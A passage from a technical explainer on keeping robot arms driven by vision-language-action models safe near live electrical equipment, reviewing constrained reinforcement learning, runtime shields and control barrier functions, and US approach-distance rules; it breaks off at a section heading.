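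They tried two remedies. In the first, a separate vision-language model judged the scene about every 20 steps and could make the arm hold still, but it missed some hazards. In the second, they added demonstrations of the robot backing away from dangerous instructions. The models learned to react to superficial features of the image or wording, so they failed when safe and unsafe cases had similar images or wording. This is a serious limitation for electrical work, because a live terminal and a dead one can look identical.

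### How far household tests resemble maintenance

SafeVLA-Bench covers some of the skills a robot needs to replace a meter, including opening doors, inserting parts, working among objects it must not disturb and following steps in order. But its scenes contain no people, and most of its rules concern force or displacement. Near a high-voltage conductor, a robot can violate a safety rule before touching anything, because current can jump through the air. The models tested are also general-purpose, not the software in the power-line robots described earlier.

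The percentages therefore don't transfer to maintenance. A developer could get more relevant ones by running the same kind of check on simulated switchgear, with the required clearance from each live part as a rule. The household results still show that a high completion rate is no evidence of safety, and that further training on successful demonstrations doesn't by itself teach a policy which jobs to refuse.

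### Putting a limit on violations

Safe reinforcement learning changes what the policy trains for. Its usual starting point is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It describes the job as a set of states and actions, with probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. Each step t earns a reward rₜ for progress on the task and incurs a cost cₜ, typically 1 if the robot breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The aim is to choose the policy parameters θ so as to

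maximize J_r(θ) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ], subject to J_c(θ) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ b

Here E is the average over many runs, b is the limit, and γ discounts later costs as it does later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a violation 300 steps into a job counts about 5% as much as one at the start, so this discounting poorly suits jobs where the robot reaches the live equipment late.

The standard way to solve this problem is to put a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, on violations. Training then seeks to maximize J_r(θ) − λ(J_c(θ) − b), and adjusts λ as it goes. One update has four steps:

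1. The current policy runs in a simulator, which records rewards and costs.
2. The software estimates two numbers for each action taken: A_r, how much more reward it led to than the policy's average from that state, and A_c, how much more cost.
3. It combines them into a single score, (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ), and changes θ to make actions with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule keeps each change small.
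4. It updates the price to max(0, λ + α(J_c − b)), where α is a step size. The price rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they drop below it.

Suppose the policy averages 13.5 violations a run, the limit is 2.3, λ starts at 0.001 and α is 0.035. These are close to the values in the best-known application to VLAs, described below. A shortcut gives A_r = 0.5 but adds one violation, so A_c = 1. The shortcut's score is initially about 0.5, so training encourages it. The first update raises λ to 0.001 + 0.035 × 11.2 = 0.39, and the score drops to 0.08. If the policy still averages 12.3 violations, the next update raises λ to 0.74. The score falls to −0.14, and training begins to discourage the shortcut.

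### How a policy can meet the limit and still kill someone

The limit applies to an average, so frequent minor events and rare fatal ones go into the same total. Suppose an employer allows 0.10 violations per job and compares two policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Bumps the cabinet | 5% of jobs | 12% of jobs |
| Touches a live conductor | 1 job in 10,000 | never |
| Average violations per job | 0.0501 | 0.12 |
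| Meets the limit of 0.10 | yes | no |
| Live contacts in 250,000 jobs | 25 | 0 |

A fleet of 100 robots doing ten jobs a day would complete 250,000 jobs in 250 working days. Over those jobs, the policy that satisfies the constraint would touch a live conductor 25 times, while the policy that violates it would never touch one.

Assigning a higher cost to live contact can still let an unsafe policy pass. At a cost of 1,000, policy A averages 0.15 and fails, but a policy that touches a live conductor once in 25,000 jobs averages 0.09 and passes, despite making ten contacts a year.

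A separate constraint could limit the expected number of live contacts per job to one in a million. In principle, this would also limit the probability of a contact to one in a million, because the probability of at least one contact cannot exceed the expected number. But contacts are too rare for training to enforce the limit. Fifteen million simulated steps, at 600 steps a run, make 25,000 runs, in which policy A would touch the conductor two or three times. If each update of the penalty weight λ averages over 32 runs, one contact raises λ by about 0.035/32, or 0.001, so λ would still be close to zero when training ended.

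Developers can respond by starting many simulated runs close to the conductor, so that contacts become common enough to learn from. They can also replace the average penalty with conditional value at risk, which is the average penalty in the worst runs. With a penalty of 1,000 for live contact, policy A's worst 1% of runs average about 11, compared with 1 if it never touched the conductor. The ordinary averages are only 0.15 and 0.05. Conditional value at risk gives rare contacts more weight, but they still have to occur in training.

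### SafeVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a VLA. The paper introduced a simulated test, Safety-CHORES, in which a mobile robot finds an object in a house, picks one up, or does both. The houses contain five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that the robot has seen but can no longer see, clusters of fragile items, precariously balanced objects, and dangerous equipment such as active stoves and exposed wiring. Each violation counts as 1, whatever its consequences.

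The comparison started with a model trained on demonstrations and continued its training with reinforcement learning in three ways. FLaRe used only the task reward, a second method subtracted a penalty for violations from the reward, and SafeVLA used a penalty with an adjustable weight. The table gives the success rate and the average number of violations per run in houses not used for training.

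| Training | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| Penalty in the reward | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

SafeVLA had the fewest violations on every task, and its success rate did not fall. Zhang and colleagues report 83.58% fewer violations than FLaRe. That figure matches the reduction in total violations across the three tasks, so it depends mainly on the hardest task. The hazards placed in the training houses mattered as much as the algorithm. When the team used the same training method in simple one-room scenes without these hazards, the policy averaged 5.0 violations on the finding task instead of 1.9.

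The limit was 20% of the number of violations at which FLaRe had settled. On the finding task, this limit was about 2.3 violations a run. It is a sensible research target, but it is based on an unsafe policy's behavior rather than on how much harm would be acceptable.

Total violations fell 85% under SafeVLA, but contacts with dangerous equipment were more frequent than under FLaRe. That category matters most here because it is the closest to live wiring. Collisions in corners fell from 7.79 a run under FLaRe to 0.54 under SafeVLA, while contacts with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065, or from 4 to 13 over 200 runs. Those counts are small enough that chance could explain the difference, and both models had fewer such contacts than the original model, which averaged 0.218 a run.

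### ShieldVLA

A Lagrangian penalty applies even where the robot is in no danger. Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that this makes policies overcautious in safe states while still allowing occasional serious violations. They instead push the policy toward safety only where a learned estimate indicates that the robot may be unable to stay safe.

The estimate comes from reachability analysis, which runtime shields also use. Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s, for example the distance to a live conductor minus the required clearance. The value of the state is the worst margin that the robot will experience from there if it acts as safely as possible:

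V(s) = max over policies of (min over t of ℓ(sₜ))

Suppose an arm is 10 centimeters from a conductor and must stay at least 3 centimeters away, so its current margin is 7 centimeters. It can brake at 2 meters per second squared. If it is moving toward the conductor at 0.5 meters per second, it needs 6.25 centimeters to stop, and V is +0.75. At 0.6 meters per second it needs 9 centimeters, so V is −2 and a violation is unavoidable, even though the current margin is still 7 centimeters.

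Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot that works from camera images, so ShieldVLA trains a second network, the safety critic, to estimate it for each state and action. The training target for the critic is

Q(s,a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), E[max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)] }

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. An action is only as safe as the worse of two things: the margin now and the best outcome still available afterwards.

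Training then uses only the task reward in states where the critic's Q for the policy's intended action is above a small threshold. In the other states, it ignores the reward and changes the policy to increase Q. This push grows stronger while average cost exceeds a limit, as a Lagrange multiplier does, but it applies only in these states. After training, the robot runs the policy without the critic.

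The critic needs a margin for every image, which a vision-language model supplies by answering questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room remains to maneuver. The software calibrates these scores using only a record of whether anything unsafe happened in each run.

Tayal and Nambi compared the method with SafeVLA and with ordinary training in five simulated tests. They counted a run as a success only if it reached the goal without any violation. The table gives the success rate and then the average safety cost per run.

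| Test | No safety term | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car avoiding obstacles | 8%, 45.7 | 22%, 2.7 | 32%, 1.3 |
| Small wheeled robot | 30%, 22.2 | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.9 |
| Safety-CHORES, finding | 45%, 13.2 | 59%, 1.8 | 68%, 1.4 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 15%, 14.1 | 34%, 9.0 | 49%, 5.5 |
| Arm reaching past a post | 10%, 45.0 | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.5 |

ShieldVLA did better than SafeVLA in every test. The paper reports an average safety cost reduction of 57%, although the five reductions in its results average about 47%. When Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic but applied it as a penalty everywhere, the wheeled robot's success rate fell from 54% to 33%, while its cost rose only from 6.9 to 7.8. Limiting where the penalty applied therefore mainly helped the robot finish more jobs cleanly.

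SafeVLA's success rate is also lower under the stricter definition. It found the object in 86.5% of runs in its own paper, but did so without a violation in 59% of runs here. If the two tests are comparable, it found the object but broke a rule in about a quarter of runs. Reaching past a post is the test most like working beside a conductor, and ShieldVLA failed or broke a rule in more than half of its runs on that test.

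The critic still has the problem with averages. The formula takes the worst margin over time, but it averages over possible outcomes. If an action leaves the arm 2 centimeters clear 999 times in 1,000 and 5 centimeters too close once, the average margin is almost +2 centimeters, and the critic rates the action as safe.

Its margins are also rough. In difficult images just before a collision, the vision-language model's scores ranked an unsafe image as riskier than a safe one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the scores with a plain collision signal reduced the arm's cost from 3.5 to 1.2, but success fell from 45% to 25%. For work beside live parts, an employer might well prefer the plain signal despite the lower success rate.

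### Objections and replies

Learning by trial and error on live switchgear is too dangerous, so both teams trained their robots in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy on futures predicted by a video model, because ordinary constrained training explores unsafely and needs a great deal of practice. Fan and colleagues used a less demanding method. They recorded 1,600 simulated runs of π0.5 and formed 607 pairs in which both runs succeeded from the same starting position but only one was safe. Training the model to prefer the safe run raised its share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The method worked because the model already succeeded almost every time.

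**Dependence on the simulator.** If a simulated wire bends differently from a real one, a policy can learn a clearance that doesn't hold on site. Zhang and colleagues report that their policy transferred to a real two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. They provide videos but no count of trials or violations. They also had to convert the camera images into estimated object positions first. Peng and colleagues also tested a real robot and found that simulated and real results agreed only partly. Tayal and Nambi did not test a real robot.

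Training reduces the kinds of violations that were defined in advance. To test whether it also reduces others, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to propose new categories from recorded runs, such as improper contact with electrical appliances. Violations in that category fell from 0.351 per run under FLaRe to 0.015 under SafeVLA. This is encouraging, but the original rules already covered more than 95% of the events in each new category, so the test included few new hazards. ShieldVLA uses a larger model to suggest further questions when the safety scores rank images wrongly. Neither technique would reveal a hazard that leaves no trace in the recordings, such as voltage, which is invisible to a camera. The simulator would have to represent voltage, and the robot would need a sensor for it.

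**No guarantee outside the training conditions.** *VLSA* (2025) objects that reinforcement learning makes safety a soft objective and leaves no mechanism to enforce it when the robot runs. Zhang and colleagues respond that on impossible tasks SafeVLA averaged 2.2 violations and FLaRe 71.7, so SafeVLA's caution did not depend on the task going well. But changes of color raised SafeVLA's violations on the fetching task from 9.0 to 15.3. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) likewise found that changes to the scene or the image reduced safety far more than changes to the wording of an instruction. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that their safety claims are empirical and that the critic learns only about regions the policy visits during training.

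Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* that an action can be harmless in itself and still leave the policy with no safe way to finish. An arm might reach into a cabinet without touching anything, then be unable to complete the job or withdraw without passing too close to a conductor. Their software leaves the trained policy unchanged. When an alarm triggers, it compares several possible next actions and favors those more likely to lead to safe completion; otherwise, the policy's own action goes ahead. In six Safety-CHORES settings, the software lowered average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5% and kept the success rate within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's.

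## How does a runtime shield stop an unsafe action?

A runtime shield predicts the result of each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would break a safety rule or make a later violation unavoidable. In simulated tabletop tests, shields raised the share of collision-free runs from around 20% to between 69% and 91%, but the robot completed fewer tasks in some task groups. The shield's mathematical safety guarantees hold only if it has accurate information about the robot's surroundings, a correct model of the robot, enough computing speed and a safe fallback action.

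### From the policy's action to the motors

A shielded robot repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The policy outputs an action.
2. The shield estimates the state of the robot and the position of nearby objects, and predicts what the action would lead to.
3. If the prediction satisfies the safety rules, the motors receive the action unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the shield sends a different action, either the nearest safe command or a fixed fallback action such as holding still.

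A shield works on an already trained policy, and nobody has to interpret the policy's parameters. A reviewer can separately examine the shield's rules and its model of the robot, which are far smaller than a VLA. The main types of shield differ in how they make the prediction in step 2.

### Shields computed as a game

The term "shield" comes from work on temporal logic, in which Roderick Bloem and others proposed attaching one to a system to enforce its rules while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learned policies. An engineer supplies the rules and a coarse model of everything the surroundings might do. Software turns the rules into an automaton like the lockout checker, then combines it with the model to form a game. On each turn the environment makes a move and the robot responds with an action, and the robot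 loses if it ever breaks a rule.

To find the safe actions, a computer starts with W₀, the set of all states that break no rule, and repeatedly removes states from which the environment could force a loss:

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : for every environment move e, some action a leads to a state in Wₖ }

When no more states can be removed, the remaining set W contains every state from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. The shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in W. The computer works out which actions are allowed before the robot starts work, so the shield only has to look them up.

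The paper's example is a water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 liters. The open valve lets in up to 2 liters a second, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield blocks any command to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. If the valve opened at 94 liters, it could let in 6 more before it was allowed to close, and the tank would reach 100.

To apply the same method to lockout, the engineer has to add an assumption that a step-by-step checker leaves implicit, which is that nobody moves a locked switch during the work. An arm inside a terminal box needs several steps to withdraw. If the model allows someone to close the breaker at any moment, the box could become live before the arm is out, so the shield would forbid all contact. On site, the padlock makes the assumption reasonable.

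Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only when, in the model, that action could lead to a violation. But the method needs a finite list of states and actions, so it suits steps such as "open the valve" better than the continuous movement of an arm. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses formal verification to find where a policy needs a shield.

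### Control barrier functions

For continuous movement, engineers often use a control barrier function h(x), which is positive while the robot's state x is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe region. Near a conductor, h could be the distance to the conductor minus the required clearance. *ContactRL* (2025) instead uses a barrier function to cap the kinetic energy of an arm that touches people, so the shield slows the arm only when ½mv² would exceed the limit.

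Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the mathematics that most of these shields now use. The robot's motion has the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the command, f is how the state changes without a command and g is the command's effect. The rate of change of h is then ḣ = ∇h·(f + gu). In its simplest form, the safety condition is

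ḣ ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number called the gain. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large and only slowly when it is small.

If the robot starts safe and the condition ḣ + αh ≥ 0 holds, h can shrink toward zero but never cross it. The derivative of e^(αt)h is e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), which is then never negative. So e^(αt)h never decreases, and h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

The shield then looks for the command closest to the policy's that meets the condition:

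minimize ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −αh

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The condition is linear in u, so it can be written p·u ≥ q, with p = gᵀ∇h and q = −αh − ∇h·f. If the policy's command satisfies it, the command passes unchanged. If not, the nearest permitted command is

u = u_policy + p(q − p·u_policy)/‖p‖²

For an arm that follows velocity commands, the shield reduces movement toward the hazard without changing sideways movement. Each additional hazard adds another condition, and a solver then computes the adjusted command numerically.

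### An arm approaching a conductor

Take the arm from the ShieldVLA example, 10 centimeters from a conductor with a required clearance of 3 centimeters, so h starts at 7. The policy keeps commanding 10 centimeters per second toward the conductor. If v is the speed of approach, then ḣ = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With a gain of 2 per second and an update every tenth of a second, the shield produces these speeds:

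| Time (s) | Margin h (cm) | Permitted speed (cm/s) | Actual speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 7.00 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.00 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 4.00 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.4 | 3.20 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.6 | 2.05 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The shield starts to act at 0.3 seconds. From then on the margin shrinks by a fifth at each step, to 0.8 centimeters after one second and 0.1 after two.

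A higher gain lets the arm work faster near the boundary. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents this adjustability as an advantage over shields that usually intervene only at the boundary. But a high gain can let the arm move too fast for its motors to stop it in time. With a gain of 10, the arm could approach at 70 centimeters per second with 7 centimeters left. If it brakes at 2 meters per second squared, it needs more than 12 centimeters to stop.

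In that situation no command satisfies both the safety condition and the motor limits, so the quadratic program has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that can rule this out in advance, but only for systems with linear dynamics. Another approach is to subtract the braking distance from h, so that a fast arm counts as closer to the boundary than a slow one.

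### What other shields must know in advance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates V, the worst-margin value that ShieldVLA's critic only estimates, and uses it as h. A shield can let the policy act freely while V is positive and take over when V reaches zero. Computing V for every state is difficult for robots with many joints. With 50 grid points per dimension, a robot with two positions and two speeds has about 6 million states, while an arm with seven joints, each with a position and a speed, has about 6 × 10²³.

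A predictive filter plans only from the current state. At each step it searches for a short sequence of actions whose first action is close to the one the policy proposed, that breaks no rule, and that ends in a state known to be safe. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies this method to cars driven near their physical limits.

An even simpler shield checks whether a trusted controller could take over, such as a basic program that retracts the arm along the path it came in on. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three shields of this kind. Model predictive shielding simulates the policy for one step and then the trusted controller, and accepts the policy's action if the whole path is safe. Gatekeeper tries many switching times and accepts the action if any of them gives a safe path. A backup control barrier function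 defines h as the smallest margin along the trusted controller's path and solves a quadratic program as before, without ever switching to that controller.

| Type of shield | What engineers must supply | What the shield does at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-logic game | Rules, and a finite model of the surroundings | Looks up the permitted actions |
| Control barrier function | A valid h, a gain, and a model of the motion | Finds the nearest safe command |
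| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | A full model of the motion, and V for every state | Looks up V and takes over at the boundary |
| Predictive filter | A model of the motion, and a safe place to end | Plans a short safe sequence |
| Trusted controller | The controller, a model, and a safe place to end | Simulates a switch to the controller |

### When a safe action leads to a dead end

All these methods look ahead because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains, an action that violates no constraint now can still lead to a state where disaster is unavoidable. Feasible-Future Decoding, the method of Nguyen and colleagues introduced earlier, also covers states from which another controller could avoid disaster but the robot's own policy could not.

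In the simplest version of their theory, the score of an action a is

score(a) = π(a) × Z(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses the action, and Z(a) is the probability that it then finishes without breaking a safety limit. Suppose a policy reaches straight into a cabinet with probability 0.6 and then finishes safely with probability 0.1. It goes around a cable with probability 0.3 and then finishes safely with probability 0.5. Multiplying each pair gives scores of 0.06 and 0.15, so the robot should go around, even if both first movements are harmless.

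Calculating Z exactly would require simulating many possible futures, so the software uses a rough substitute. For example, when the policy repeats a movement that has just failed or caused a collision, the software ranks about a dozen alternatives by the policy's preference, the predicted safety of the next movement and a score based on the run so far.

Nguyen and colleagues compared this with a "local" method that considers only the policy's preference and the safety of the next movement. They tested both methods on the simulated household tasks from SafeVLA, with policies trained either for the task alone or for both the task and safety. The table shows the success rate and the average safety cost per run.

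| Task and training | Policy alone | Local method | Feasible-Future Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, task only | 89.4%, 1.66 | 77.5%, 0.93 | 89.4%, 1.63 |
| Pick up, with safety | 92.5%, 0.40 | 85.0%, 0.26 | 93.1%, 0.34 |
| Find, task only | 78.0%, 7.97 | 67.5%, 0.93 | 75.5%, 3.39 |
| Find, with safety | 85.0%, 1.12 | 81.5%, 0.26 | 85.0%, 0.86 |
| Fetch, task only | 48.8%, 15.05 | 30.8%, 2.97 | 51.2%, 10.78 |
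| Fetch, with safety | 57.0%, 3.47 | 36.6%, 1.74 | 55.8%, 3.01 |

The local method was the safest in every comparison, but its success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Its runs were also shorter, which left less time for violations. Feasible-Future Decoding kept the robot working but allowed more violations, including about 2.5 per run on the fetching task even with the safety-trained policy. It helps the robot choose better actions but does not guarantee that the robot stays within a limit.

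The look-ahead score accounts for only part of the gain. Removing only that score raised violations in five of the six settings but lowered them in the sixth, where success also improved by 3 points. The software relied on the simulator for safety costs, which a real robot would have to measure another way.

### Shields on vision-language-action models

A control barrier function needs distances, but a VLA works from images. *VLSA* describes a shield that computes the distances from camera data. A vision-language model identifies the one object most likely to be in the robot's way, and depth cameras locate it. The software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the object and another around the robot's gripper assembly, sets h to the distance between them, and solves the quadratic program. Solving the program takes 0.36 milliseconds per step.

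The shield was tested in 1,600 simulated runs of tabletop tasks with added obstacles. With the policy π0.5, it raised the share of collision-free runs from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the arm knocked over fewer objects that then blocked its work. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

VLSA protects only the gripper assembly, and only from one object. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extends protection to the whole arm and anything it holds. Sensors build a three-dimensional map of occupied space. The software then solves Poisson's equation to produce a smooth function h that is zero at every obstacle surface and positive in free space. The software applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object, and enlarges the obstacles to cover the gaps between points.

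Wilkinson and colleagues tested both shields on the same tasks under revised rules for counting collisions. They also gave VLSA the identity of the obstacle. The table lists task success first, then the share of collision-free runs.

| Task group | No shield | VLSA | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied layouts | 57.8%, 20.8% | 73.8%, 70.5% | 72.2%, 89.8% |
| Varied commands | 49.8%, 27.8% | 85.2%, 88.2% | 57.8%, 86.8% |
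| Varied objects | 49.5%, 26.8% | 68.2%, 73.5% | 39.0%, 94.2% |
| Long tasks | 39.5%, 17.0% | 45.0%, 59.8% | 53.0%, 94.0% |
| All | 49.1%, 23.1% | 68.1%, 73.0% | 55.5%, 91.2% |

VLPSA had a third as many runs with collisions as VLSA, but the two finished the job without a collision about equally often, in 52.1% and 54.4% of runs, compared with 18.3% without a shield. With varied objects, VLPSA reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0%. Wilkinson and colleagues found that after the shield pushed the arm off its path, the policy sometimes tried to grasp an object the shield was protecting. Still, the share of varied-object runs that were both successful and collision-free rose from 20.8% to 38.2%.

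In demonstrations on a real arm, VLPSA avoided clutter, a ball and a person who repeatedly tried to interfere while it put a banana in a bowl, but no collision rate was measured. To let the arm reach the banana, the software removed the banana and the bowl from the obstacle map, so the shield gave no protection from the object the robot was supposed to touch, which in maintenance work may be an electrically live part.

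### What the guarantees assume

The shield's geometry has to be right. VLSA's proof requires the ellipsoid to enclose the whole obstacle, but the software removes stray readings by discarding the 20% of measured points farthest from the center. If some of those points belonged to the obstacle, part of it could lie outside the ellipsoid. VLSA attributes the remaining collisions mainly to errors like this, to choosing or locating the wrong object, and to parts of the arm that the shield doesn't cover. VLPSA's map can miss an object that no sensor has detected.

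The robot must also move as the model predicts. VLPSA's guarantee assumes that the joints closely follow the commanded speeds, and Wilkinson and colleagues found that unexpected contact can break this assumption. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) assumes that obstacles stay almost still. Its shield tests 1,024 random arm positions at a time and looks for a region where, with 99.5% confidence, fewer than 2% of positions collide. This bound is useful for a cluttered shelf, but near a conductor, one of those few collisions could be fatal.

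The shield must calculate quickly because the arm keeps moving in the meantime. If VLPSA used a single 1-centimeter grid for its whole workspace, each update would take 262 milliseconds, and an arm moving at 50 centimeters per second would travel 13 centimeters in that time. VLPSA therefore uses a coarse grid with a fine one around the task. This reduces the update to 8.5 milliseconds, in which the arm travels less than half a centimeter.

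Finally, a shield can only work if a safe action exists. There may be none when a fast object approaches an arm that cannot move away within its speed limits. Gao and colleagues stress that a shield needs a fallback for when its optimization fails, as well as rules for returning control to the policy. The usual fallback is to hold still, but that may be wrong beside a live circuit.

Some shields replace the geometric model with a trained network and lose the guarantee. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to judge short sequences of actions before the robot executes them. The network wrongly passed 2% of invalid sequences and took 184 milliseconds per check. After a rejection, the policy proposes another sequence, which the network could also misjudge. If the policy proposed ten invalid sequences in a row and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one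 would pass would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%.

### Do shields make robots useless?

Critics reasonably worry that strict shields will leave robots unable to work, since a shield could prevent every collision by never letting the robot move. Measured intervention rates show that this can happen, but whether it does depends heavily on the shield's design.

In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, a robot had to travel along a corridor that a faster obstacle repeatedly swept through. The robot could shelter in a side pocket. The simulation compared three shields that used the same trusted controller. The backup control barrier function changed the robot's command in 71.2% of steps, and model predictive shielding changed it in 44.7%. With either of these shields, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. Gatekeeper changed the command in only 12.5% of steps. The robot reached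 the goal with this shield because gatekeeper detected that it could leave the pocket now and take shelter later.

A low intervention rate isn't evidence of safety, however. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests a learned shield that follows safety instructions in ordinary language. On two collision-avoidance tasks, the shield intervened at rates of 18% and 13%, but the robot still collided in 46% and 72% of runs. The choice of replacement action also affected the results. On a task with a required order of steps, the intervention rate was 32% and the success rate was 52% when the shield substituted the safe action closest to the policy's. When it substituted the action it ranked highest, the intervention rate was 49% and the success rate fell to 33%.

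Shields can also make a robot more useful. In *CarryOn* (2026), a real arm trained without obstacles had to move a carrot past an obstacle. It completed the task without contact in all 20 attempts with a shield and in none of 20 without one. The same shield helped less in harder simulated tests. With the policy OpenVLA-OFT, it reduced violations from 42.0% under VLSA to 17.2%, but jobs finished without a violation rose only from 12.3% to 14.8%.

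Much of the lost success occurs because the shield moves the arm somewhere the policy never saw in training, and the policy then behaves erratically. This happened with VLSA when the shield lifted the arm unusually high. One solution is to keep the arm on the policy's own path and only slow it down. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) reports task success up to 68% better with this method than with reactive shields such as control barrier functions. But slowing down can't get the arm around an obstacle that stays in its path.

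Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, instead changed the demonstrations without collecting more of them. They recorded people completing each task along curved paths and paths offset to the left or right, so that the policy would learn to continue after the shield moved the arm. On a real arm with obstacles, safe success reached as much as 90%, compared with 0% for the ordinary policies. Recording these paths didn't require obstacles, so a maintenance developer could collect them on de-energized equipment.

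## Can a robot be kept safe at a live circuit?

In published tests, shields have kept robot arms a few centimeters from parts they must not touch, but only in simulation or beside switches that carried no voltage. The safety rules for live work require much larger distances, mostly to allow for a human worker's mistakes and reactions. An engineer who wants a smaller distance for a robot must work out how far the robot's errors could move it. The engineer must also decide what the arm does when it gets too close, and in one simulation study that choice affected the results more than the definition of the forbidden region did.

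### When the rules allow live work

US rules allow live work on the wiring of ordinary premises only as an exception. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Selection and use of work practices* (2022) requires employers to de-energize live parts before anyone works on or near them. An employer may leave the power on only after showing that switching it off would create extra hazards, as with life-support equipment, or isn't feasible, as with some electrical tests that need a live circuit. Parts below 50 volts are exempt if they pose no added risk of burns or arc explosions. Parts that are switched off but not locked or tagged still count as live.

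Only qualified people may work on live parts, and they may not reach blindly into places that could contain live parts. A robot is, in effect, reaching blindly when glare on a wire spoils its depth measurement and its arm keeps moving.

Utilities follow a separate OSHA rule, 29 CFR 1910.269, which lets qualified employees work on live lines and normally requires two employees to be present above 600 volts. NFPA 70E, a consensus standard for electrical safety at work, resembles the rule for ordinary premises. According to e-Hazard's *What Changes Were Adopted by NFPA 70E in 2024?*, the standard treats live work as an exception to a policy of making equipment electrically safe first.

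The 2027 edition of NFPA 70E also requires a second person for some live work. According to *Changes to Article 130* (Phillips, 2026), the requirement applies when the job needs a live-work permit that specifies protective equipment against shock or arc flash. The second person must have emergency training and stay outside the danger boundary. NFPA (2026) describes the requirement as applying when live work puts a worker at risk of injury. If a robot does the job with nobody inside the boundary, no worker faces that risk until someone has to go in and free the robot.

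### Approach distances

Current can jump through the air, so the utility rule sets a minimum approach distance. This distance is the air gap needed to withstand the largest voltage surge expected on the line, plus an allowance for human error and movement. The distances below are between a live part and a person or object at ground voltage.

| Voltage between phases | Air gap | Human allowance | Minimum distance |
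|---|---|---|---|
| 50–300 V | none set | none set | avoid contact |
| 301–750 V | 2 cm | 31 cm | 33 cm |
| 5.1–15 kV | 4 cm | 61 cm | 65 cm |
| 46.1–72.5 kV | 39 cm | 61 cm | 100 cm |
| 169.1–242 kV | 170 cm | 31 cm | 201 cm |
| 550.1–800 kV | 657 cm | 31 cm | 688 cm |

An appendix to the rule, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, shows how OSHA calculates the air gap. For a 15-kilovolt line, the steps are:

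1. Divide by √3 to get the voltage to ground, 8.7 kilovolts, and multiply by √2 to get its peak, 12.2.
2. Multiply by 3, because switching and faults can cause surges three times the normal peak. This gives 36.7 kilovolts.
3. Divide by 0.85 to get 43.2 kilovolts. A gap that sparks half the time at 43.2 kilovolts sparks only about once in 1,000 times at 36.7.
4. Find the gap that sparks at 43.2 kilovolts in a table of test results. It is 3.7 centimeters, which the rule rounds up to 4.

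Thin air insulates less well, so the minimum distance increases with altitude. At nearly 3,000 meters, the altitude of the Gannan job described earlier, a US crew would have to multiply 65 centimeters by 1.2 and stay 78 centimeters away.

The rule for ordinary premises has similar distances, such as 61 centimeters at 2–15 kilovolts. Brainfiller's *2024 NFPA 70E Changes* reports that NFPA 70E revised its tables in 2024 to align with OSHA's.

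The allowance for human behavior makes up 94% of the required distance at 15 kilovolts, but less than 5% at 800 kilovolts. Live-line robots mostly work on 10-kilovolt lines, where this allowance makes up nearly all of the required distance.

### Why these distances don't fit a robot

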